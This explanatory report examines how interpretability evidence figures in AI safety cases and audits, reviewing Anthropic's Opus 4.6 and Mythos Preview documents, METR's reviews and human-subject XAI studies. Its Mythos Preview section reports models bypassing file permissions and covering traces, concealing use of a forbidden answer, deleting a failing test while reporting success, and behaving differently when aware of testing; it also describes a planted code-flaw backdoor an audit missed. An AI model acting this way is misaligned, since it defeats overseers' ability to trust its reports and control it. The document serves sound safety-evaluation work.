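# How safety cases and audits should weigh interpretability evidence that has not been validated on humans

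## What is interpretability evidence, and what would it mean to validate it on humans?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers before it produces the next word. Another set of numbers, the weights, determines how each layer transforms the activations. Training sets the weights, so engineers do not choose them one by one, and no design document records what a given activation stands for. Interpretability researchers therefore build tools to read activations, or to change them and see what the model does. An interpretability finding is a claim about the inside of a model based on this work.

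Developers have begun to use these findings to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a company account of one of the newer tools, describes using it to test two models before release. By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) described the tool as common in pre-deployment audits. The people who must act on a finding, such as a safety lead, an outside auditor or a regulator, usually read a sentence about an activation rather than examine the activation itself. Researchers have tested few of the tools on readers like them.

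Suppose a developer writes, in the document supporting a new model's release, that interpretability work "found no sign of hidden goals". A hidden goal is an aim that the model acquired in training, acts on, and does not disclose when asked. The developer is reporting a null finding, which means that a search for a problem found nothing. Five steps connect the model to the release decision.

1. The team runs the model on a set of inputs and records activations at certain layers and certain tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).
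2. A tool converts those activations into something legible, such as a score or a paragraph of English.
3. A reader, who may be a researcher or another AI system, judges whether the output indicates a hidden goal.
4. Somebody writes the judgement down as a claim.
5. A board, a release committee or a regulator acts on the claim.

### What the tools do and what a reader sees

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on inputs labelled for some concept, such as true and false statements, and fit a simple function that predicts the label from the activations. On a new input, the reader sees the probe's score, or a flag when the score crosses a threshold. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to two weaknesses. Probes require a clearly defined concept and carefully chosen data, and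 they detect correlations, so a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. A probe for hidden goals would also need labelled examples of models that have them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary of "features". It is trained to reproduce the activation while keeping most features switched off. A person or a language model then labels each feature after looking at the texts on which it responds most strongly. The reader sees a list of labelled features with their strengths, usually beside sample texts. Much of the information in the activations can be lost in this process. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well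 as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to h. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

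FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many activations. A score of 0 means that reconstruction from the text was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reader sees one set of paragraphs for each token. The training objective does not require these paragraphs to be readable or true. They stay readable because training starts from summaries that another model wrote and a penalty discourages drift from ordinary language.

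An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes training on about a million examples that combine text with activations. The researcher writes a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone, and the software adds the recorded activations at the placeholders. The oracle answers in plain English but doesn't explain how it reached the answer. Oracles often guess wrong, and their training does not teach them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tests five methods of assigning a confidence level to an oracle's answers. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated method was to sample twenty answers and measure how much they agree. An oracle may also reconstruct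 the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, a confound that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations and compare its output before and after. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a vector from an NLA explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanations at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed rabbit to mouse, habit to house and carrots to cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half of the time. Because the researchers intervened on the activations, the result is evidence about causes, which a probe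 score on its own is not.

### Where the chain can break

The choice of what to record can weaken interpretability evidence before any tool runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 represents a safety test as a test without writing that it is one. They ran the NLA on fifty random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as positive if a grading model found signs of test awareness in any of the fifty explanations. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, this procedure found less test awareness than the model had openly written in its responses. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the samples mostly missed the small region where the awareness appeared. Even the explanations of tokens next to that region showed no sign of it.

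The choice of layer can also hide a finding. The same paper covers a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced explanations that named the motive. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not name it, though they often mentioned individual habits that followed from it. A team that happened to pick the later layer could have reported in good faith that it found no sign of hidden goals, even though the model had one.

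The tools themselves also have gaps, which a reader cannot tell apart from a clean result. SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one, according to work that Sharkey and colleagues review. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws the same distinction for oracles, since a concept can be present in an activation without appearing in the oracle's output.

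People can also misread what interpretability tools show them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools on a dataset with planted faults, and surveyed 197 more. Participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed, although all had received standard tutorials.

Writing the claim down loses further detail. The team in the example might know only that, in these transcripts and at this layer, no explanation of the sampled tokens contained text that the grader marked as a concealed aim. The written claim, "found no sign of hidden goals", omits the transcripts, the layer, the tokens and the grader. A member of the release committee who reads it quickly may, in good faith, remember it as "has no hidden goals". Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers commonly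 confuse hypotheses with conclusions.

### Safety cases and audits

The document in the example may be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what must hold; in the paper's sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope lists the conditions under which the safety case applies. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

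In the running example, the top claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable risk when the public can use it through an online service. A supporting claim would be that the model does not pursue aims of its own against its developer's wishes, and the null finding would be evidence for that. A safety case has to explain why its evidence is relevant and sufficient, which here means giving a reason to think the search would have found a hidden goal if one existed. Without that reason, the developer can report only that the search found nothing. Buhl and colleagues cite critics of safety cases in older industries who object that the format can give a false sense of assurance.

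Anthropic describes auditing as investigating whether a model is misaligned, that is, whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A developer writing a safety case instead starts from a conclusion and defends it. An audit can supply evidence for a safety case, and an independent auditor may review the finished case before decision-makers receive it.

The difference affects how much harm a faulty tool can do. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. If the explanations had been wrong, the team would have lost some time. A false lead in an audit usually gets checked in this way when someone follows it up, but a null finding in a safety case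 leaves nothing to follow up, so a false one goes unchecked unless someone plans a check.

### Faithfulness and human usability

Whether a reader reaches the truth depends on a tool's faithfulness and its human usability, and a tool can have either one without the other. A tool is faithful if its findings are true of the model, regardless of who reads them. It is usable by humans if its intended readers reach more correct conclusions with it than without it.

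*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people misread faithful explanations. It used a logistic regression and a decision tree, whose workings are fully visible, so every explanation was correct by construction. Two hundred participants judged statements about the models, some of which followed from the explanation and some of which went beyond it. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. A reader may infer that the features it changes are the most important ones, but the explanation doesn't show this. Participants drew the most unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best, such as rankings of feature importance. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits.

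Technical training does not reliably prevent people from trusting an explanation too much. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study that showed people the raw numbers an AI agent uses to rank its possible actions, without telling them what the numbers were. The numbers were real, but people could not tell from them why the agent acted as it did. Participants with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in them.

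NLAs provide examples of the opposite failure, a persuasive finding that is false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran theirs on a text about Korean historical records, one explanation contained the false claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The claim was plausible because such a text might well mention that source. The researchers found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking them by other means.

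The training objective does not rule out such errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests a publicly released NLA by replacing specific claims in its explanations with false alternatives, one at a time, and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. Reconstruction scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it detectably depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A claim that does not affect reconstruction may also still be true. But the result shows that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that any single sentence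 in an explanation is true.

Better training partly helps. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, and accuracy rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstruction target instead and also slowed the growth of invented content. But a language model judge can check only claims about the input text, such as a book title that anyone could check against the transcript. A transcript isn't enough to establish whether the model was concealing an aim, which is the sort of claim the developer's sentence depends on.

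Asking readers whether an explanation seems reasonable does not solve this. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) showed people a model's age predictions for photographs of faces, with highlighted regions as explanations. Participants rated good explanations 5.37 out of 7, spurious ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. To measure usability, researchers need a reader study, in which they know the true answers and compare what readers conclude with and without the tool. The gain in readers' success rate is the tool's uplift.

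### Three good measurements and a wrong label

Even findings that pass several technical tests can be unfaithful. Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Researchers often assign a head a role, such as "this head selects addition", on three grounds: removing the head damages the behaviour (it is necessary), a probe can read the relevant information from its activation (the information is decodable), and restoring the original activation repairs the damage (the effect is reversible). *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) adds a fourth test. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards adding.

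His clearest case concerns clock-time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Removing five selected attention heads cut the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Moving that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control activation, from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying broad context from the prompt, so it was wrong to label what it carried "addition".

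None of the heads that Quirke put through the full test passed it. The test covered roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, in three fairly small models, and his positive controls worked only in limited settings, so the results do not prove that no component carries such an instruction. But they do show that the three usual grounds together are not enough to establish a component's role. This matters for null findings, because if a team monitors a component it has labelled "concealed aims" and the component stays inactive, the null finding is informative only if the label is right.

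### Three levels of evaluation

In machine learning, the idea that an explanation needs testing on its users goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who and what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations |
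| Human-grounded | People, simplified task | Lay participants predict a model's output from an explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | No people, proxy measure | A researcher shows that a method scores better on sparsity |

Tests on real users give the strongest evidence because they measure what the tool is for, but they also cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally-grounded tests, which involve no people, were most appropriate once human experiments had already validated the kind of model or measure in question. They also allowed them where a method is immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. A later survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), describes human-grounded tests as measuring whether explanations are useful to people, and functionally-grounded tests as measuring whether they accurately reflect the model. That is close to the distinction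 between usability and faithfulness, although Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally-grounded level was broader and included any formal proxy for quality.

A method is "not validated on humans" when all the evidence for it is at the functionally-grounded level. This evidence can include more than reconstruction scores. Bazzani and Mossing built tests that have known answers and resemble real auditing work, but a language model read the NLA's output and drew the conclusions. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing game, an AI agent tried to uncover a motive that researchers had trained into a model, and a separate model graded the agent's reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader, but the study did not measure what people concluded. If a tool's intended reader is an AI agent, such a test does try the tool on its real user, but it doesn't show what happens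 when a person reads the agent's report.

An application-grounded test of the claim "found no sign of hidden goals" would give working auditors a set of models, some of which researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, along with the time and documents they would have before a real release. Only half the auditors would have the interpretability tool. A human-grounded version could ask people to read explanations of short transcripts and predict what the model does next. In the application-grounded test, the most relevant result for the developer's claim is how often auditors with the tool clear a model that has a hidden goal.

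## What part does interpretability evidence play in release decisions today?

In February 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that its assessment of the model had found no evidence of dangerous hidden aims, a claim much like the one in the running example. Interpretability was one of four kinds of evidence behind it. The documents for Opus 4.6, and for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview two months later, show how one developer uses interpretability; other companies may use it differently. For both models, the conclusion about risk also rested on other evidence. Interpretability mattered most for judging whether a model behaved well in a test because it recognised the test, which is hard to settle from behaviour alone.

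### The null finding for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 works much like a safety case. Its top claim is that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions, for example by corrupting safety research, is "very low but not negligible". Much of the argument concerns coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model would pursue across many situations while trying to keep them hidden. Three claims support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals of this kind:

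- Claim 1: Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.
- Claim 2: The alignment assessment found no evidence of them. It drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use, and external testing.
- Claim 3: The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.

Anthropic considers none of the three claims sufficient by itself, and interpretability plays some part in each. Under Claim 1, Anthropic takes some reassurance from limited interpretability work on earlier models. Claim 2 includes the null finding. Under Claim 3, Anthropic estimates what the search could have found. In that search, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated AI agents. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that this work would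 have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not expect the work to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study.

A null finding needs an estimate like this, but Anthropic's is a judgement and does not rest on a measured detection rate for the interpretability work. Anthropic does cite exercises in which its auditors caught most of the problems that researchers had deliberately created in other models. Those exercises tested the whole audit process on weaker models, and Anthropic had not fully repeated them with its newest tools. It also concedes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to get a definitive answer from them, and compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people.

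The detailed findings are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the document of test results that accompanies a release. Anthropic says there that it "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. It used SAE features, attribution graphs (maps of how internal features influence one another and the output) and what it then called activation oracles. It later renamed the last tool an "activation verbalizer" because it is trained differently from the activation oracles described earlier. The activation verbalizer is the half of an NLA that writes the explanations. The card's case studies cover odd behaviour such as misreported tool results and unexpected switches of language.

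Claim 2 would probably survive without interpretability, since the other three sources revealed no such goals either. Claim 3 would lose some support, but it also rests on the model's measured limits, such as its unreliability on complex tasks and its low success rate when told to carry out a secret task under monitoring. Anthropic says its biggest challenge is that a model may recognise tests and behave differently in them, and interpretability is harder to replace in its response to that problem. The company ran most of the evaluations its argument depends on both normally and with steering that suppressed internal signs of test awareness.

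### Explaining misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, devotes about thirty pages to the model's internals. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. The findings about the model's internals did not decide who could use it. The interpretability researchers also studied various early versions, so their findings may not fully describe the final one.

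During training, Anthropic used SAE features to search large numbers of transcripts for concerning behaviour. It chose features that matched a list of concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with uninteresting explanations, such as a model merely reading about deception. People then reviewed the most concerning groups. Because an AI system filtered the transcripts first, a case that it wrongly dismissed might never have reached a person.

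The search found real problems. In one episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activated while the model looked through the file system for information on how its task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. Anyone reading the transcript could confirm this behaviour, so the tool's contribution was to pick that transcript out of a great many.

In rare cases, early versions of the model also covered up what they had done. One version needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit, so it placed code in a configuration file that ran with privileges the model was not supposed to have. It wrote the code to disable itself afterwards, and its stated reason was that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer's output for this step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation were active. The transcript alone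 shows that the model got round a restriction and removed the traces. The interpretability evidence supports the further claim that the model was concealing its action and not just tidying up.

In another case, the model accidentally retrieved an answer it had been told not to look at, then submitted it. Its written reasoning showed that it widened the margin of error around the answer to avoid suspicion. Anthropic also relied on a small null finding in this case. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the query that exposed the answer, which suggested to the researchers that the exposure was an accident. Features for cheating became strongly active later in the same transcript, so the SAE could represent at least something relevant. This makes the earlier absence of concerning features more informative than it would be if the SAE had never responded to cheating.

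The tools did not always agree. Researchers asked the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's explanations mentioned grading on roughly 10% of tokens. The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If the team had run only the SAE, it would have seen no sign that the model was thinking about grading. However, the verbalizer's explanations may partly reflect the prompt, which told the model that most of its reward depended on passing the tests. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

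Even an accurate label can mislead a reader about what a feature does. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it did not have, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When researchers amplified the feature, the model became more likely to stop and refuse. When they suppressed it, the model also searched less, but because it pursued the task by ordinary means. The feature seems to represent both a risky action and a negative judgement of it. A reader who sees that the feature is active cannot tell from the label whether the model is about to misbehave or refuse.

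### Does the model recognise a test?

To measure how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so, Anthropic's researchers used automated behavioural audits, in which another AI model leads the tested model through simulated scenarios. They excluded transcripts whose set-up openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They ran the verbalizer at the point just before each response and graded the explanations for signs of test awareness. They found no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of those the model had not mentioned it. As a control, they examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside Anthropic and found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

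Anthropic's account of natural language autoencoders also reports more unspoken awareness in tests than in real use. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, and under 1% in real use.

The low rates in real use show that the verbalizer does not report test awareness indiscriminately, but they do not show that its reports are correct. The audits included dramatic scenarios, such as a model facing shutdown, while the control came from coding sessions. The verbalizer might describe a contrived scenario as a test because the text looks like one, whether or not the model under study represents it that way. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real high-stakes use, and transcripts of that kind would make a better control. Researchers also built a probe for test awareness,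 but it gave the figures little support because it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's readings. Both methods flagged the card's four detailed examples, so those examples cannot indicate how often the verbalizer is right overall.

Anthropic's rule for NLAs is to read for themes and check them by other means. But in the Mythos Preview card, the company counts a concept as solidly supported when the explanations mention it consistently, especially across several tokens. This repetition isn't independent corroboration, because the same tool is reading activations from the same text, and a misleading text could produce the same mistake at every token.

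Steering provides a better check. The researchers built vectors for three concepts: awareness of being in a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They suppressed each vector in an early version of the model and repeated the audits, with unrelated vectors as a control. The model mentioned tests less often, which suggests that the intervention affected test awareness. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Ordinary test results may therefore make the model look somewhat better than it is. Readers also have to take less on trust than with the verbalizer's prose, because they can compare behaviour scores with and without the intervention, but they still have to trust that the vectors represent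 the concepts they are named after.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk assessment for Mythos Preview, relies mainly on data from real use inside the company to guard against misleading tests, because a model in real use has no test to recognise. Steering is the second safeguard and covers extreme or hostile situations that seldom arise in ordinary work. Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal misalignment of this kind if it were there, and it did not apply steering in its most realistic audits. The update also reports that the steering experiments showed no increase in "risk-relevant behavior". This is consistent with the results in the system card only because the update excludes deliberate misuse by people from its threat model.

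The same document reports a failed audit. Researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the problem, although its separate monitoring system caught the harmful behaviour. Audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic does not report how its interpretability tools performed on their own, but the failure matches its warning that an audit can miss behaviour that its test scenarios never trigger.

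Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, then considered whether the model might have hidden them. It doubted this mainly because the model did poorly on tests of secret-keeping and hidden reasoning. The conclusion would probably hold without the verbalizer's readings, since Anthropic relies mainly on real use and these capability tests. Without steering, Anthropic would have less evidence about extreme situations that its staff have not yet encountered.

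### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the March 3 version of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered the information adequate for all four main claims but was less satisfied with the reasoning behind two of them. Claim 4 concerns the model's limited ability to carry out harmful plans under existing safeguards.

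| Claim, in brief | METR on the reasoning | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training is unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. The assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make harmful action very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

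Claim 2 describes only what the assessment found, so METR could agree with it while doubting that the assessment would have found a hidden goal. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over the assessment's sensitivity, meaning how readily it detects misalignment that is present. METR thought that models could probably recognise the artificial scenarios, and that results from them provided little evidence unless Anthropic also studied how often this happened and how it changed behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, it recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, against five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

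METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. Public use without major incident is also weaker evidence against a goal that a model pursues rarely or conceals well.

METR mentions interpretability in its review only when quoting Claim 2. It does not assess the several person-weeks of investigation or the steering experiments, even though steering was one of Anthropic's answers to METR's greatest concern. METR read an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked more than two dozen questions, but it does not list the model's activations or interpretability tool output among the private material it received. So METR's agreement with Claim 2 should not count as outside confirmation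 of the interpretability findings.

One recommendation does bear on such tools. METR suggested that Anthropic set aside some assessment techniques and never use them to refine a model, so that good results would reflect general alignment rather than a fix for one test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it had never used feature activations directly as a training signal. But it had sometimes fixed training problems that those features revealed, which could gradually make the features less informative about the problems that remain.

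The review has two versions because Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft. The later version drops two significant issues and six minor ones. On its summary page, METR (2026) directs readers to the earlier version, which assesses the report as METR originally received it. In both versions, METR's primary disagreement is about the sensitivity of the assessment.

### What outside reviewers can examine

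METR continued to work mainly from Anthropic's written account for some months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is a fairly light review based solely on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence as the developer describes it, but not whether an interpretability researcher read an explanation correctly or chose a suitable layer.

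On October 15, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. A Ukrainian news report on the announcement, *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), gives further terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

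This kind of access could let outsiders examine the output of interpretability tools themselves or ask for a search at another layer. It is less certain that the public could then check the outsiders' conclusions, because judging whether a search was adequate may require details of the model's architecture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty, although it covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not interpretability. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

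## What happened when explanations of AI models were tested on people?

If METR's staff can look at the output of Anthropic's interpretability tools themselves, they may make their own mistakes in reading it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have measured such mistakes in experiments, mostly with older and simpler methods than the ones in Anthropic's system cards. XAI covers any method meant to make a model's behaviour understandable to people.

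### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these mentioned some form of human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 16 of the 253 were off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a study with people.

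The figure is probably too low, because the filter that cut 18,254 papers to 253 was very strict. It required a title or abstract to contain a word such as "human" or "user" followed almost immediately by a word from a short list, such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list omits "study", so the filter excludes an abstract that mentions a "user study" but has none of the listed phrases. It would also exclude the 2018 paper on apartment prices described below, whose abstract mentions 3,800 participants but has none of the phrases. Suh and colleagues answer that even if the true number were ten times higher, only 7% of papers would have human tests.

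The denominator is also open to dispute because it includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries and never claim to help a user, though Suh and colleagues believe these are a small minority. The count of 128 is generous because it includes any paper that tested its method on people in any way. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Many of the 128 only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly worse.

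Surveys of narrower sets of papers find higher rates of user studies. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model identified user studies in 11% of the papers and new methods in 77%. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers. The estimates therefore range from under 1% to about 20%, depending on which papers a survey includes. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they left out.

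*Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that contain user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues searched the whole field to measure how much of it tests on people, while Pičulin and colleagues gathered only papers that do, to assess how good the tests are. The count of 607 therefore doesn't show what share of the field tests on people, but it suggests that Suh and colleagues' filter missed a great many studies.

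Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies they gathered were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation. Without a baseline group that does the same task with no explanation, nobody can calculate uplift. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the model, like the random highlights in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* Most studies also used participants and settings that were little like the real ones. Suh and colleagues noticed the same problem in their 128 papers, many of which recruited college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts.

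### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it goes wrong. The researchers ran four pre-registered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants could see these numbers, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. These two versions made the same prediction for every apartment but one, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to how they had presented the model.

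Participants who saw the numbers in the two-feature version were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model any more closely than other participants did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The model overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's numbers corrected this mistake less than participants who could not. This experiment had 1,250 participants. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, produced the same result.

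In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The fourth experiment returned to the earlier order, and the difference came back, but only among participants who received no warning. When participants saw a warning in red text that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, those who could see the numbers did about as well as those who could not. The researchers think the extra information had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

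The harm from transparency therefore depended on the display, and a simple change removed it. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and a price formula is far easier to understand than several paragraphs about an activation. But the experiments show that someone can become good at predicting what a model normally does while becoming no better, or even worse, at noticing when it makes a serious mistake. The two-feature display would succeed in a reader study that measured only prediction, but an auditor deciding whether to clear a model needs to notice serious mistakes.

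### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

In the apartment experiments, people could see the model's error by looking at the apartment, but an auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting faults in image models. The models relied on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For example, if a hospital's tag appears on all the X-rays of young children, a model may learn to estimate age from the tag.

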